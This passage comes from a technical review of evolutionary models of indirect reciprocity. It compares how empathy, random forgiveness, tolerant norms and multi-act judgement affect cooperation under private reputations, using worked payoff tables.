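At E = 0.5, g_D = 0.833 × 0.02 + 0.167 × 0.98 = 0.18, and the benefit has to be more than 0.833/0.653 = 1.28 times the cost. At E = 1, g_D is 0.057 and the required ratio is 1.06. At E = 0, discriminators and defectors both have a goodness of one half, so the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough. The following table adds a case in between, and gives earnings for b = 5 and c = 1:

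| Empathy E | Goodness of discriminators | b/c needed to resist a defector | Discriminator earns | Rare unconditional cooperator earns | Rare unconditional defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none is enough | 1.96 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1.28 | 3.27 | 2.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 96% | 1.06 | 3.77 | 3.55 | 0.28 |

At this ratio of benefit to cost, discriminators resist defectors once E passes about 0.11. They have more difficulty taking over a population that already contains many defectors. With b = 5 and c = 1, they must start at 59% of the population when E is 0.25, 36% when E is 0.5 and 21% when E is 1, with defectors making up the rest.

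Raising empathy (E) from 0 to 0.5 increases goodness by 33 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 13. The difference comes from how disagreements multiply. Under egocentric Stern Judging, a small share d of bad opinions becomes about 2d after the next round of judgements. Empathetic observers ignore their own opinions, so they don't penalise a donor for a disagreement, and 2d becomes 2(1 − E)d. Disagreements therefore grow if E is below 0.5 and die out if it is above. If nobody made errors, goodness would be 1/(2(1 − E)) up to E = 0.5 and 100% from there on. Errors make this threshold less sharp, but goodness still rises steeply as E approaches it.

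Discriminators fare better under Simple Standing than under Stern Judging when observers have no empathy. With the same error rates and no empathy, their goodness under Simple Standing is 83%, exactly the same as under Stern Judging at E = 0.5. Under Simple Standing, observers who disagree with a donor about the recipient still approve if the donor helps, and donors help in half of all disagreements. Half-empathetic observers under Stern Judging also excuse half of the disagreements, though not the same half.

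Under Shunning, empathy raises goodness from 2% to 34%, the same level as with public reputations. It can't raise goodness further, because even an observer who agrees with the donor condemns anyone who meets a bad recipient.

### The best norm depends on how empathetic people are

Radzvilavicius and colleagues first modeled an infinite population in which E was fixed and the shares of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors changed according to payoff. Under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning, more of the possible starting mixtures led to cooperation when empathy was higher. Empathy had no effect under Scoring, because its observers ignore the recipient's reputation.

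The cooperative outcome was a population of discriminators under Stern Judging and Shunning, but usually a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators under Simple Standing. With b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02, the paper's formula for this mixture gives 22% discriminators and 78% unconditional cooperators at E = 0. Discriminators make up the whole population only when E exceeds about 0.78.

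In the mixture at E = 0, players help in about 97% of encounters. But so few discriminators are left to refuse defectors that defecting loses them almost nothing: a rare defector earns 3.87, compared with 3.88 for everyone else. That difference is enough to protect cooperation in an infinite population, but in a finite one a small random fluctuation can allow defectors to invade.

The researchers then simulated finite populations of 100 players. In each generation everyone played with everyone else, and each player judged every donor on one randomly chosen encounter. Players then copied successful strategies and occasionally switched strategy at random. The researchers averaged cooperation over 150,000 generations in each of 50 replicate populations.

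Cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete as empathy rose. At high empathy, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and then Scoring. As empathy approached zero, Scoring came first because empathy doesn't affect it, while Stern Judging and Simple Standing fell below it. Shunning produced the least cooperation at every level of empathy. Results were similar when players could help with any probability between 0 and 1.

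Earlier simulations repeatedly found Stern Judging to be the best norm, but they assumed that reputations were public. When reputations are private, Stern Judging is among the best or the worst norms, depending on whether observers take the donor's view.

The size of the effect also depended on how often people tried strategies at random. As random changes became more frequent, Stern Judging and Simple Standing did worse at high empathy and better at low empathy. At the highest rate, an average of one random change per generation across the whole population, the population moved between cooperation and defection by chance, and the level of empathy hardly mattered.

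### Would empathy spread by itself?

So far E has been a fixed parameter. To find out whether it would evolve, Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced a rare newcomer with a slightly different E into a population of discriminators who all had the same E. If the newcomer earns more than the residents, its level of empathy spreads, and the calculation starts again from the new level. E stops changing when no newcomer with a slightly different E would earn more than the residents.

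A newcomer with more empathy than the residents condemns fewer people, so it helps more often, at a cost c each time. Its own reputation may also change, because residents see it helping people it would otherwise have refused. Empathy spreads if the newcomer gains more from the extra help it receives than it loses by giving extra help.

Under Stern Judging, whether a newcomer benefits from thinking better of people depends on the residents' empathy. Fully empathetic residents approve of any newcomer who acts on its own opinions, whatever they are, so thinking better of people costs it money without improving its reputation. Fully egocentric residents are evenly split in their opinions of everyone and approve of help no more often than of refusal. The newcomer benefits only between these extremes, where most people have a good reputation with most observers and some of those observers judge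 by their own opinions.

If nobody made errors, empathy (E) would grow whenever both E and 1 − E exceeded c/b. For b = 5 and c = 1, E would have to be between 0.2 and 0.8. With both error rates at 0.02, the paper's formula narrows this range to between 0.27 and 0.73. A population that starts below 0.27 loses its empathy, and its discriminators can then no longer resist defectors. Once defectors have taken over, empathy drifts at random because nobody acts on their opinions. A population that starts above 0.27 moves to 0.73, where its members regard about 93% of each other as good.

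A larger benefit lowers the threshold at which empathy starts to grow and raises the level it finally reaches. If the benefit is less than about 3.4 times the cost, empathy does not grow from any starting level. The paper's invasion equations for Stern Judging swap two small error terms. Correcting them changes the starting threshold from 0.27 to 0.25, the final level from 0.73 to 0.74, and the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio from 3.4 to 3.3, but does not change the argument.

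Under Shunning the threshold is lower, at about 0.19 for the same values, and above it empathy rises to 1. Even fully empathetic observers condemn every refusal under this norm, so thinking well of people and helping them is always advantageous. But in the resulting population, only 34% of people have a good reputation.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues conclude that Simple Standing can't sustain empathy in the long run and that defectors eventually take over. Under Simple Standing, empathy at first moves towards the same level from any starting point. At b = 5 and c = 1 that level is about 0.76, just below the 0.78 that discriminators need to keep out unconditional cooperators. As these cooperators spread, they reduce the reward for empathy, which lets in more cooperators. Empathy eventually falls to zero, leaving the mixture in which defectors earn almost as much as everyone else.

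The researchers checked the invasion analysis against simulations of 100 discriminators in which E changed by small random steps and spread by imitation, and the populations evolved as predicted. They also report that empathy under Stern Judging and Shunning remains stable when strategies evolve alongside it. The analysis does not explain how a population would first get above the threshold, which at b = 5 means taking the donor's view in about a quarter of judgements.

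### What full empathy has in common with public reputation

The bottom row of the table, where discriminators earn 3.77 and a rare defector earns 0.28, matches the row for Stern Judging under public reputations in the first section of this report. Radzvilavicius and colleagues point out that at E = 1 their formulas coincide with those of *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, which assumed that everyone shares one opinion of each person. In both cases, observers judge a donor by the opinion the donor acted on, either because there is only one opinion or because fully empathetic observers adopt the donor's.

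People in the fully empathetic population still disagree, so the model doesn't quite assume the problem away. With a goodness of 96% and independent opinions, two people hold different views of about 7% of the population, and under Shunning the figure is 45%. Cooperation survives these disagreements because they no longer damage anyone's reputation. This adds to the theory of public reputations by showing that Stern Judging requires a match between the opinion a donor acts on and the opinion an observer judges by, and that general agreement is only one way to get that match.

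Judging donors from their own viewpoint also fits the principle of consistency that Peña and colleagues found in successful norms. Whenever opinions differ, egocentric observers punish discriminators who follow their own action rule, while empathetic observers don't.

Gossip can produce the same match without anyone judging from another person's viewpoint. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) describes people who form private opinions and then either copy the opinions of random peers or consult a single source. Suppose each person consults the source about a recipient with probability Q and adopts its view. A donor and an observer then both do so with probability Q², and if no errors occur along the way, the equation given above holds for goodness with Q² in place of E. Q would have to be about 0.71 to have the same effect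 as E = 0.5.

### How could an observer know what the donor thinks?

Gossip requires people to pass on their opinions, whereas an empathetic observer has to discover the donor's opinion of the recipient. Masuda and Santos ask what mechanism would let the observer do this. The model doesn't contain one and instead gives empathetic observers accurate knowledge of that opinion.

Honest mistakes about the donor's opinion would do limited damage. Under Stern Judging, an observer who guesses that opinion wrongly reaches the opposite verdict, so a wrong guess has the same effect as any other assessment error. If fully empathetic observers guess wrongly with probability w, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed to resist defectors rises from 1.06 to 1.06/(1 − 2w). That is 1.33 if they're wrong one time in ten and 2.13 if they're wrong one time in four. At b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators could still resist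 defectors if observers were wrong up to about 39% of the time.

But the observer has to base this guess on something other than the donor's act. An observer might reason that Ann must think Dan is bad because she refused him, and people refuse those they think are bad. That reasoning would justify every refusal, including a defector's, and reputations would stop carrying any information. The observer would have to know what Ann had seen Dan do, or what she had said about him before she had a reason to excuse herself. A donor's later explanation is weak evidence, since every defector can say that the recipient deserved it.

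Masuda and Santos also ask what should happen if Chloe has better information about Bob than Alice does. This can't happen in the model, where everyone's opinions are equally accurate and an observer loses no accuracy by using the donor's. Outside the model, full empathy would excuse a donor who refused to help a deserving person out of ignorance. That seems fair to the donor, but it also means that no one's reputation suffers for failing to find out whether a recipient deserves help.

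### When many people watch the same act

The assumption that each observer judges a different encounter, which makes the opinions of donor and observer independent, matters less than it might appear.

Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, examined what happens without this assumption. If 60% of all opinions are good and people's opinions are independent, two people agree about a third 52% of the time. If everyone instead thinks well of the same 60% of people, they always agree. Krellner and Han simulated 171 strategies in populations of 100 and developed equations that track agreement as well as average reputation at any rate of observation. They showed that some norms lead to high agreement even though everyone judges privately.

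Their model has no empathetic observers, but its implications for empathy are easy to work out. At E = 1, the observers' opinions of the recipient drop out of the equation, so whether those opinions are independent doesn't affect average goodness. Fully empathetic observers who watch Ann refuse Dan all judge her by her own opinion of him, so they reach the same verdict except for individual errors. At E = 0.5, the egocentric half of the observers still judge by their own opinions. Any extra agreement between those opinions and the donor's raises goodness, so the 83% in the worked example is, if anything, too low.

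### Empathy that stops at the edge of one's group

A more serious simplification is that observers are equally likely to take any donor's viewpoint, even though Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that adults often fail to empathise with people from unfamiliar social or cultural groups.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models a population divided into groups. Members of a group share all their opinions, while different groups form their opinions independently. The model doesn't include empathy, but sharing every opinion with donors in one's own group has the same effect on average reputations as always judging those donors from their own viewpoint. The results for two equal groups therefore also apply to a population in which people empathise fully with their own half and not at all with the other.

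Under Stern Judging with both error rates at 0.02, people in such a population regard 97% of their own group as good but only 47% of the other group. The average is 72%, and the population can resist a defector only if the benefit of helping is at least about 1.69 times the cost. If observers took the donor's view half of the time regardless of group, they would regard 83% of people as good, and the required ratio would be 1.28. The overall amount of empathy is the same in both cases, but when it is confined to groups, nothing repairs the disagreements between groups.

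Kessinger and colleagues found that with three or more groups, cooperation under Stern Judging fell further, and discriminators eventually lost their resistance to defectors. Simple Standing was much less sensitive to the number of groups, and its discriminators continued to resist defectors. Dividing the population into groups did less damage when individuals preferred to deal with their own group.

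### People who follow a different norm

All the results for empathy assume that everyone, including defectors, judges others by the same norm. Kessinger and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving two groups different norms and letting people move to the group that earned more. When each group shared its opinions, Stern Judging could generally spread from a minority against Scoring, Simple Standing or Shunning, except against Shunning when benefits were low. When people judged privately, Stern Judging did poorly, and Simple Standing beat the other norms over a range of benefits. Stern Judging's success against other norms therefore also depends on donors and observers using the same opinions.

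These contests don't cover a strategy that can exploit full empathy. In the worked example, an unconditional defector refuses many people whom it regards as good, and empathetic observers condemn it for that. Suppose instead that a newcomer regards everyone as bad and refuses everyone. Observers who take its view find that it has refused only bad people, and under Stern Judging they approve. Its goodness is 98%, slightly above the discriminators' 96%, because it never tries to help and so never fails. With b = 5 and c = 1 it earns 4.80 while they earn 3.77, and it could invade at any ratio of benefit to cost.

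Radzvilavicius and colleagues acknowledge the danger, suggesting that full empathy might favour selfish norms under which people judge everybody bad as an excuse for never helping. By their equations, when b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators under Stern Judging earn more than this newcomer only if empathy, E, lies between about 0.25 and 0.74.

After the correction, these limits are the same as those between which empathy grows. A newcomer's payoff changes linearly with the share of people it thinks well of, so wherever thinking slightly better of people raises its payoff, thinking badly of everyone lowers it by more. Both effects disappear at the same point. Under Stern Judging, empathy therefore evolves to exactly the level at which a person who thinks badly of everyone, and helps nobody, gets the same payoff as everyone else. Selection then no longer removes such people, and their numbers can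 drift upwards by chance.

Shunning is immune, because its observers condemn a refusal whatever the donor thought of the recipient, but it supports little cooperation. Simple Standing offers no protection at full empathy, since its observers also approve of refusing to help bad recipients. Public reputations do protect Stern Judging, because a donor can't justify a refusal with a private opinion that nobody else shares. Full empathy and public reputations therefore lead to the same equations when everyone follows one norm, but full empathy is the weaker safeguard when somebody doesn't.

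## Does occasional, random forgiveness restore cooperation?

An observer has to know what the donor thinks to take the donor's view. Forgiveness doesn't require this knowledge, because people let a random share of offences pass. In games between two people who meet repeatedly, this is a well-known way to restore cooperation after errors.

Suppose Ann and Ben play Tit-for-Tat, so each starts by helping and then copies the other's last move. If Ann fails to help once by mistake, Ben refuses her in the next round, Ann refuses him in the round after, and they keep taking turns to refuse until another error occurs. Under Generous Tit-for-Tat, a player who was just refused helps anyway with probability q. Each refusal then leads to another with probability 1 − q, so one error causes an average of (1 − q)/q further refusals, which is nine if q is 0.1 and one if q is 0.5.

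Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to reputations in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*. Under their Generous Scoring rule, observers always regard a donor who helps as good, and regard one who refuses as good with probability q. Players help those they regard as good. Like ordinary Scoring, where q is zero, the rule makes no exception for justified defection.

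### How much can people forgive?

Take a large population where everyone sees every act and nobody makes errors. A donor's reputation lasts until their next turn as donor, and on average they are a recipient once in between. Refusing saves the cost c. It also lowers the donor's chance of receiving the benefit b from 1 to q, an expected loss of (1 − q)b. Refusing doesn't pay as long as this loss is at least c, so

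q ≤ 1 − c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, people can forgive up to 80% of refusals before defecting becomes profitable.

But this limit only deals with defectors. The next table applies the same reasoning when observers misread 5% of acts, taking help for refusal or refusal for help:

| Chance q of forgiving a refusal | Goodness of discriminators | Discriminator earns | Rare unconditional cooperator earns | Rare unconditional defector earns |
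|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 3.05 | 3.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 93% | 3.74 | 3.85 | 2.15 |
| 0.78 | 99% | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 4.53 |

Forgiving one refusal in ten raises goodness from 50% to 76%, which undoes most of the damage from errors. But at any q below 0.78, unconditional cooperators still earn more than discriminators, because discriminators risk their reputations each time they refuse and unconditional cooperators never refuse. Above 0.78, defectors earn the most. Discriminators again earn an amount between the other two, so at best all three tie, which happens at only one value of q.

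The equilibrium condition in the paper is therefore an equation, not an upper limit. For a population of n people it is

q = 1 − [1 + (n − 2)δν] / [1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)ν] · c/(δb)

Here δ is the probability that two people who have just met will meet again, ε is the chance of misreading an act between two other people, and ν is the share of such acts that a person sees. In a very large population this reduces to q = 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b]. This gives q = 0.8 without errors, as in the simple derivation, and q = 0.78 with 5% errors, as in the table.

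*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gives the same formula for public reputations. Sharing opinions makes no difference here, because observers who use Scoring ignore the recipient's reputation.

### What errors and missed observations change

Errors make forgiveness more necessary, but they also reduce how much forgiveness is compatible with equilibrium. When observers misread acts, helping earns a good reputation less reliably, and refusing to help sometimes earns one by mistake. This shrinks the reward for helping, so helping stays worthwhile only if people forgive less.

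Errors of action work the same way. If an intended act turns into its opposite with probability e, the equilibrium changes as if the benefit had fallen from b to (1 − 2e)b, so an error rate of 10% is equivalent to losing a fifth of the benefit. Schmid also considers defectors who disguise their refusals as help. In a large population with b = 5 and c = 1, no amount of strictness can sustain cooperation through reputation once the disguise works more than 80% of the time.

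Incomplete observation matters little. If people see a tenth of what others do, fewer of them learn of any given refusal, but those who do remember it for longer because they take longer to see the person act again. In a very large population the two effects cancel out, and ν disappears from the formula. In a small group, ν still has some effect. With 50 people, δ = 0.5 and 5% errors, q is 0.77 if everyone sees everything, 0.74 if they see a tenth, and 0.60 if they see nothing of what happens between others. In this last case people rely only on their own experience, so Generous Scoring becomes Generous Tit-for-Tat.

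The advantage of reputation is greatest when people rarely meet twice. At b = 5 and c = 1, Generous Tit-for-Tat requires δ to be at least 0.2, while Generous Scoring requires only about 0.006 in a group of 50 with 5% errors. Schmid and colleagues also prove that, as errors become vanishingly rare, if neither of these strategies can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, no other strategy can, even one that remembers everything and uses much more complex norms.

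### A tie is weak protection

At the equilibrium value of q, a lone newcomer earns the same as everyone else whatever it does. *Exact conditions* calls norms with this property equalizers. Generous Scoring is therefore not evolutionarily stable, because a newcomer that departs from it does no worse.

An equalizer doesn't guarantee cooperation. The same paper describes another equalizer, Cautious Scoring, under which people who help a bad person usually get a bad reputation, and people who refuse to help one always do. With b = 5, c = 1 and very rare errors, helping raises the chance of a good reputation by 20 percentage points whoever the recipient is, just as under Generous Scoring. But bad reputations persist under Cautious Scoring, and only half the population has a good one.

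Under Generous Scoring, too, discriminators and defectors earn the same only while defectors are very rare. Schmid and colleagues calculate that, in a large population without errors, discriminators earn more than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds c/[b(1 − q)]. With b = 5 and c = 1, that threshold is 20% if they never forgive, 33% if q is 0.4 and 100% if q is 0.8. So at the equilibrium level of forgiveness, a single defector in a very large population earns the same as the discriminators, but a sizeable group of defectors earns more. Discriminators keep giving to defectors, and defectors give nothing to one another.

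A population could do better against defectors by forgiving less, but this raises the relative payoff of unconditional cooperators, and the trade-off produces cycles. In simulations with 50 players who could try any values of q and the other probabilities in their strategy, populations were mostly near unconditional defection or near a strategy that always rewarded help and sometimes forgave refusals. Conditional cooperators displaced defectors, and then more generous players displaced the conditional cooperators.

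Schmid and colleagues take the simulations as evidence that people could learn to forgive at a suitable rate by trial and imitation. But cooperation based on reputation declined quickly once random changes of strategy exceeded about one per generation. Players who rely on reputation need many others like themselves, and frequent random changes prevent them from forming a large majority. Direct reciprocity is less sensitive to these changes because it needs fewer such players. If two people meet again with probability 0.99, a minority of about 0.25% playing Tit-for-Tat is enough to do better than defectors, compared with 20% for strict Scoring.

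### Adding generosity to the leading eight

Random forgiveness can enable Scoring to sustain cooperation, which it fails to do otherwise. The leading eight start from a better position because they already excuse justified defection. Their main problem when reputations are private is that players form too many bad opinions of each other. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested whether forgiveness would help them too in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*.

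They distinguished two kinds of generosity. With assessment generosity, an observer who should judge a donor bad under the norm instead judges them good with probability g₁. With action generosity, a donor who should refuse to help under the norm instead helps with probability g₂. Both kinds can only make people more lenient, and both apply equally to all offences. Under Stern Judging, for example, observers are as likely to forgive someone for refusing a good person as for helping a bad one. Generous Scoring is Scoring with assessment generosity.

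The researchers first fixed everyone's strategy, using the same mix of 90 players and the same 5% error rate as Hilbe and colleagues. The table gives the opinions of the norm's followers, with generosity set at 5%:

| Norm | Generosity | Fellow followers judged bad | Defectors judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | none | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| L1, Standing | assessment | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| L1, Standing | action | 10.9% | 7.4% |
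| L7, Staying | none | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| L7, Staying | assessment | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| L7, Staying | action | 13.1% | 5.0% |

Assessment generosity, which only changes bad judgments to good ones, made followers of the same norm think worse of each other. It also roughly doubled the share of defectors with a good reputation. The same happened under the other six norms.

Generosity can cause misjudgments even without errors. When players saw everything and never misread it, followers of Standing without generosity judged each other good and every defector bad. With 5% assessment generosity, they judged 4.1% of their fellows bad and 7.2% of defectors good. The second figure is above 5% because a pardon can last beyond the encounter in which it was given. Under Standing, a good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good, so an observer who forgives a defector still considers it good until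 it next refuses someone the observer considers good.

### How a pardon starts a quarrel

To see why followers lose respect for each other, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara follow Standing and Dan always refuses. Dan refuses Ann. Ann and Cara now think he is bad, but Ben happens to forgive him. The next time Ben is the donor and Dan the recipient, Ben helps him. Ben loses c, and Dan will never help him in return.

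Then Cara meets Dan and refuses him. Ann approves, because she also thinks Dan is bad. Ben thinks Dan is good, so he marks Cara as bad for refusing him. Ben's private forgiveness has had the same effect as an assessment error, even though nobody misread anything.

Ben keeps his good reputation after helping Dan, because Standing allows good people to help bad ones. Four of the leading eight norms (Consistent Standing, L5, Stern Judging and Judging) don't allow this. Under those norms, Ann and Cara would mark Ben as bad for helping Dan, and Ben would still mark Cara as bad for refusing.

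Action generosity works differently because everyone can see it. Suppose Ben agrees that Dan is bad but helps him anyway. Ben still thinks Dan is bad, so he approves when Cara later refuses to help Dan. Under Standing, Ann and Cara also continue to think well of Ben. Such gifts can also settle existing disagreements. If Ben wrongly thinks Cara is bad but helps her, observers who think well of her have no reason to judge him bad. This explains why the share of fellow followers judged bad falls slightly, from 11.6% to 10.9%. However, some of the extra gifts go to defectors.

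Under norms that forbid good people to help bad ones, a generous gift does more harm. Schmid compares it to a public error, since everyone who agrees that the recipient is bad condemns the donor.

### What happens when strategies compete

Better opinions don't necessarily help a norm survive, so the researchers also repeated Hilbe and colleagues' contests, in which each norm competes with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

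Under the Standing norm, defection prevailed 65.8% of the time without generosity, 67.0% with 5% action generosity, and 78.6% with 5% assessment generosity. Both kinds of generosity made followers of Standing a little harder for unconditional cooperators to displace, since followers who forgive each other lose fewer benefits. But both also made it harder for the norm to return after defectors had taken over, because a newcomer who forgives defectors more often gives more away and gets nothing back.

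Staying was the only norm that gained from action generosity. Generosity of 5% increased its share of the time from 24.3% to 27.4%, and cooperation was highest when donors helped about 8% of the people they would normally refuse. Even then, cooperation remained low, and unconditional defection was still the most common state. The same two effects operate under Standing and Staying, but they are so closely balanced that a small difference between the norms reverses the result.

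The researchers then varied both kinds of generosity between 0 and 50% for all eight norms. Consistent Standing, the most successful norm, did best with no generosity. Simple Standing, L4, L5, Stern Judging and Judging failed to sustain cooperation at any combination of the two. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers changed the benefit, the error rate or the share of acts observed, though action generosity did more harm when errors were frequent or the benefit was large.

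Generosity did increase cooperation when everyone followed the same norm and nobody could change strategy. The problem arises when generous players compete with players who take advantage of them.

In the earlier example of Stern Judging, with one observer per act and 2% assessment errors, discriminators earned 2.00 and a rare defector earned 2.50. If observers turn 30% of their bad verdicts into good ones, goodness rises from 50% to 71%. Discriminators then earn 2.83 and the defector only 2.55, so forgiveness makes the norm resistant to defectors. But a rare unconditional cooperator now earns 2.95 and can spread, which lets defectors back in. Once defectors have taken over, a lone follower of the norm regards 59% of them as good and helps them without getting any help in return.

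With a single observer per act, forgiveness can change which rival is the threat, but it can't put discriminators ahead of both.

### Why Scoring gains more than the leading eight

Schmid, Shati and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that under the leading eight, a generous donor bears the cost c and also risks a bad reputation for helping someone whom others consider bad. Under Generous Scoring, helping always improves the donor's reputation, which can make up for the cost.

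The explanation fits Stern Judging and the other three norms that forbid good people to help bad ones. It doesn't fully fit Standing, where generosity still fails even though such help doesn't harm a good donor's reputation. Generosity fails there because the gift usually earns the donor nothing. Observers who agree that the recipient is bad would have excused a refusal, so the donor gives up c for a good reputation that was already secure. Under Scoring, observers never excuse a refusal, so forgiving a bad recipient can still protect the donor's reputation.

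This also limits action generosity when reputations are public. If one of the leading eight strategies prescribes refusing a bad person, refusing is then strictly better than helping, so a donor who sometimes helps earns less. *Exact conditions* notes that, for this reason, no random action rule can be evolutionarily stable.

Random forgiveness in judgement, by contrast, need not weaken a norm when reputations are public. *Exact conditions* shows that, under a norm that ignores the donor's previous reputation, discriminators are evolutionarily stable exactly when helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by more than c/b and helping a bad recipient raises it by less than c/b. Under Generous Scoring, both increases equal c/b, which is why it only ties.

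With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% assessment errors, Stern Judging stays strictly stable even if the community pardons up to 79% of the offences it would normally condemn. Everyone adopts each pardon, so one person can't forgive an offender whom others still condemn. Schmid, Shati and colleagues conclude that generosity under complex norms spreads disagreement unless the whole population coordinates it.

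## Does forgiveness work better when it is built into the rule?

When observers forgive at random, Ben may pardon Dan while Ann and Cara still condemn him, and the pardon doesn't depend on how Dan usually behaves. A rule can improve on this by making everyone lenient towards the same kinds of act, or by making leniency depend on a person's record. Researchers have tried this with norms that tolerate helping bad people, judgements based on several acts, and reputations with more than two values.

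### Norms that tolerate help to bad people

Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, simulated 100 players who could be discriminators, unconditional cooperators or unconditional defectors. Each discriminator saw each act with probability 0.01, so an act had about one observer on average. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 3, and both error rates were 3%. Each generation lasted 100,000 encounters, but only the last 10,000 counted towards payoffs, which gave opinions time to settle. Players then tended to copy those who had earned more, and about one in a thousand changed strategy at random.

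The researchers ran each norm 100 times, starting from a population of discriminators. They counted a run as stable if defectors made up less than half of the population after 100 generations. The cooperation figures below are averages of only the runs in which cooperation exceeded 50%.

| Norm | Stable runs, private | Cooperation, private | Stable runs, public | Cooperation, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
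| Staying | 97% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Simple Standing | 77% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| Scoring | 72% | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| Shunning | 35% | no figure | 100% | 56% |
| Stern Judging | 9% | 51% | 100% | 94% |

Staying and Simple Standing are the tolerant norms here because a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good under both. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, that donor becomes bad, and both norms did badly once reputations were private.

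When reputations were private, unconditional cooperators spread under the tolerant norms because they never risked their good reputations by refusing to help anyone. But they didn't take over, and the two types settled into a mixture that could still keep defectors out.

Okada and colleagues found that these mixtures could produce more cooperation than public reputations did, provided that the benefit was more than twice the cost and fewer than 1% of players changed strategy at random. The possible gain is small, however, because with 3% errors of each kind, public discriminators already help about 94% of the time (97% × 97%), and even a population of unconditional cooperators would help only 97% of the time. The runs that varied the benefit also began without defectors and allowed no random changes of strategy, so no defector could appear. In the table, where defectors could appear, private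 reputations raised cooperation by one percentage point under Staying and lowered it by nearly two under Simple Standing.

The mixtures didn't last indefinitely either. Both types earned almost the same, so their shares drifted by chance, sometimes leaving too few discriminators to stop defectors. To recover, a population needed about 15% discriminators under Staying and 40% under Simple Standing. Averaged over all possible starting mixtures, the chance of reaching cooperation was 76% under Staying and 33% under Simple Standing.

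These results look much better than those of Hilbe and colleagues, probably in large part because players tried new strategies more often. In Hilbe and colleagues' main simulations, one strategy nearly always took over before another appeared, so a lasting mixture of strategies was unlikely.

### Look twice, forgive once

A tolerant norm still lets a single act decide someone's reputation. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, let observers consider several acts instead. An observer picks M of a donor's acts at random, judges each by the norm, and regards the donor as good if at least a share q of them were good. If each act has a probability p of looking good, the donor gets a good reputation with probability

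Σ (M choose m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵐ, summed over every whole number m from qM to M

With two acts and q = 1/2, one good act is enough, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)². Michel-Mata and colleagues call this rule "look twice, forgive once". With q = 1, both acts must be good, and the formula becomes p².

Suppose observers misread each act with probability 0.02. A person who always helps gets a bad reputation only if the observer misreads both acts, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A person who always refuses good recipients gets a good reputation if the observer misreads at least one act, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, or about 4%. The next table compares this with other ways of judging:

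| How observers judge | Constant helper has a bad name | Constant refuser has a good name |
|---|---|---|
| One act | 2% | 2% |
| Two acts, one good act is enough | 0.04% | 4% |
| Two acts, both must be good | 4% | 0.04% |
| One act, with 98% of bad marks pardoned at random | 0.04% | 98% |

The last row shows why a second look works better than a random pardon. An observer who sees one act would have to pardon 98% of bad marks to protect the constant helper equally well, and nearly every defector would then have a good reputation. An observer who looks twice pardons a bad act only after seeing a good one, which defectors rarely perform.

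### When good people also refuse

The example leaves out discriminators, who help some people and justifiably refuse others. Scoring counts each of those refusals against them. By the model's equations, with both error rates at 0.02, discriminators who look twice and forgive once regard 92% of other discriminators as good when a fifth of the population are defectors, but only 41% when half are. The rule therefore protects discriminators well only when they have few people to refuse.

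When almost everyone is a discriminator, they do have few people to refuse. Their goodness g then satisfies

g = 1 − (0.98 − 0.9408g)²

which gives 99.8%, compared with 34% when observers see one act. If observers require two good acts, goodness falls to 0.04%, because a second look gives them another chance to find a refusal.

Under Stern Judging, the problem is disagreement about whether a refusal was justified. Suppose nobody makes errors and 10% of opinions are bad. A donor and an observer then disagree about a recipient with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If observers judge a donor on one act, the share of bad opinions nearly doubles to 18% after the next round. If they judge on two acts and consider the donor bad only when both look wrong, the share falls to 0.18² = 3.2%, then to 0.4% after another round, and disagreements die out.

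The next table gives goodness and average earnings for b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02. It includes a newcomer who helps with 90% probability, whatever the recipient's reputation.

| Norm and observations | Goodness of discriminators | Discriminator earns | Unconditional cooperator earns | 90% helper earns | Unconditional defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, one act | 34% | 1.32 | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.10 |
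| Scoring, look twice, forgive once | 99.8% | 3.913 | 3.912 | 3.931 | 0.19 |
| Stern Judging, one act | 50% | 1.96 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 2.45 |
| Stern Judging, look twice, forgive once | 99.8% | 3.913 | 3.912 | 3.929 | 0.21 |

Michel-Mata and colleagues report a cooperation rate above 99.8% for these values under Scoring, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning alike. This rate measures intended help, 2% of which fails, so recipients get help about 97.8% of the time. This is still a large improvement, and it doesn't require people to know each other's opinions or consult a shared source. Berger had shown in 2011 that tolerant discriminators could be stable under Scoring, and Michel-Mata and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to norms that depend on agreement about the recipient.

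### Who can still take advantage

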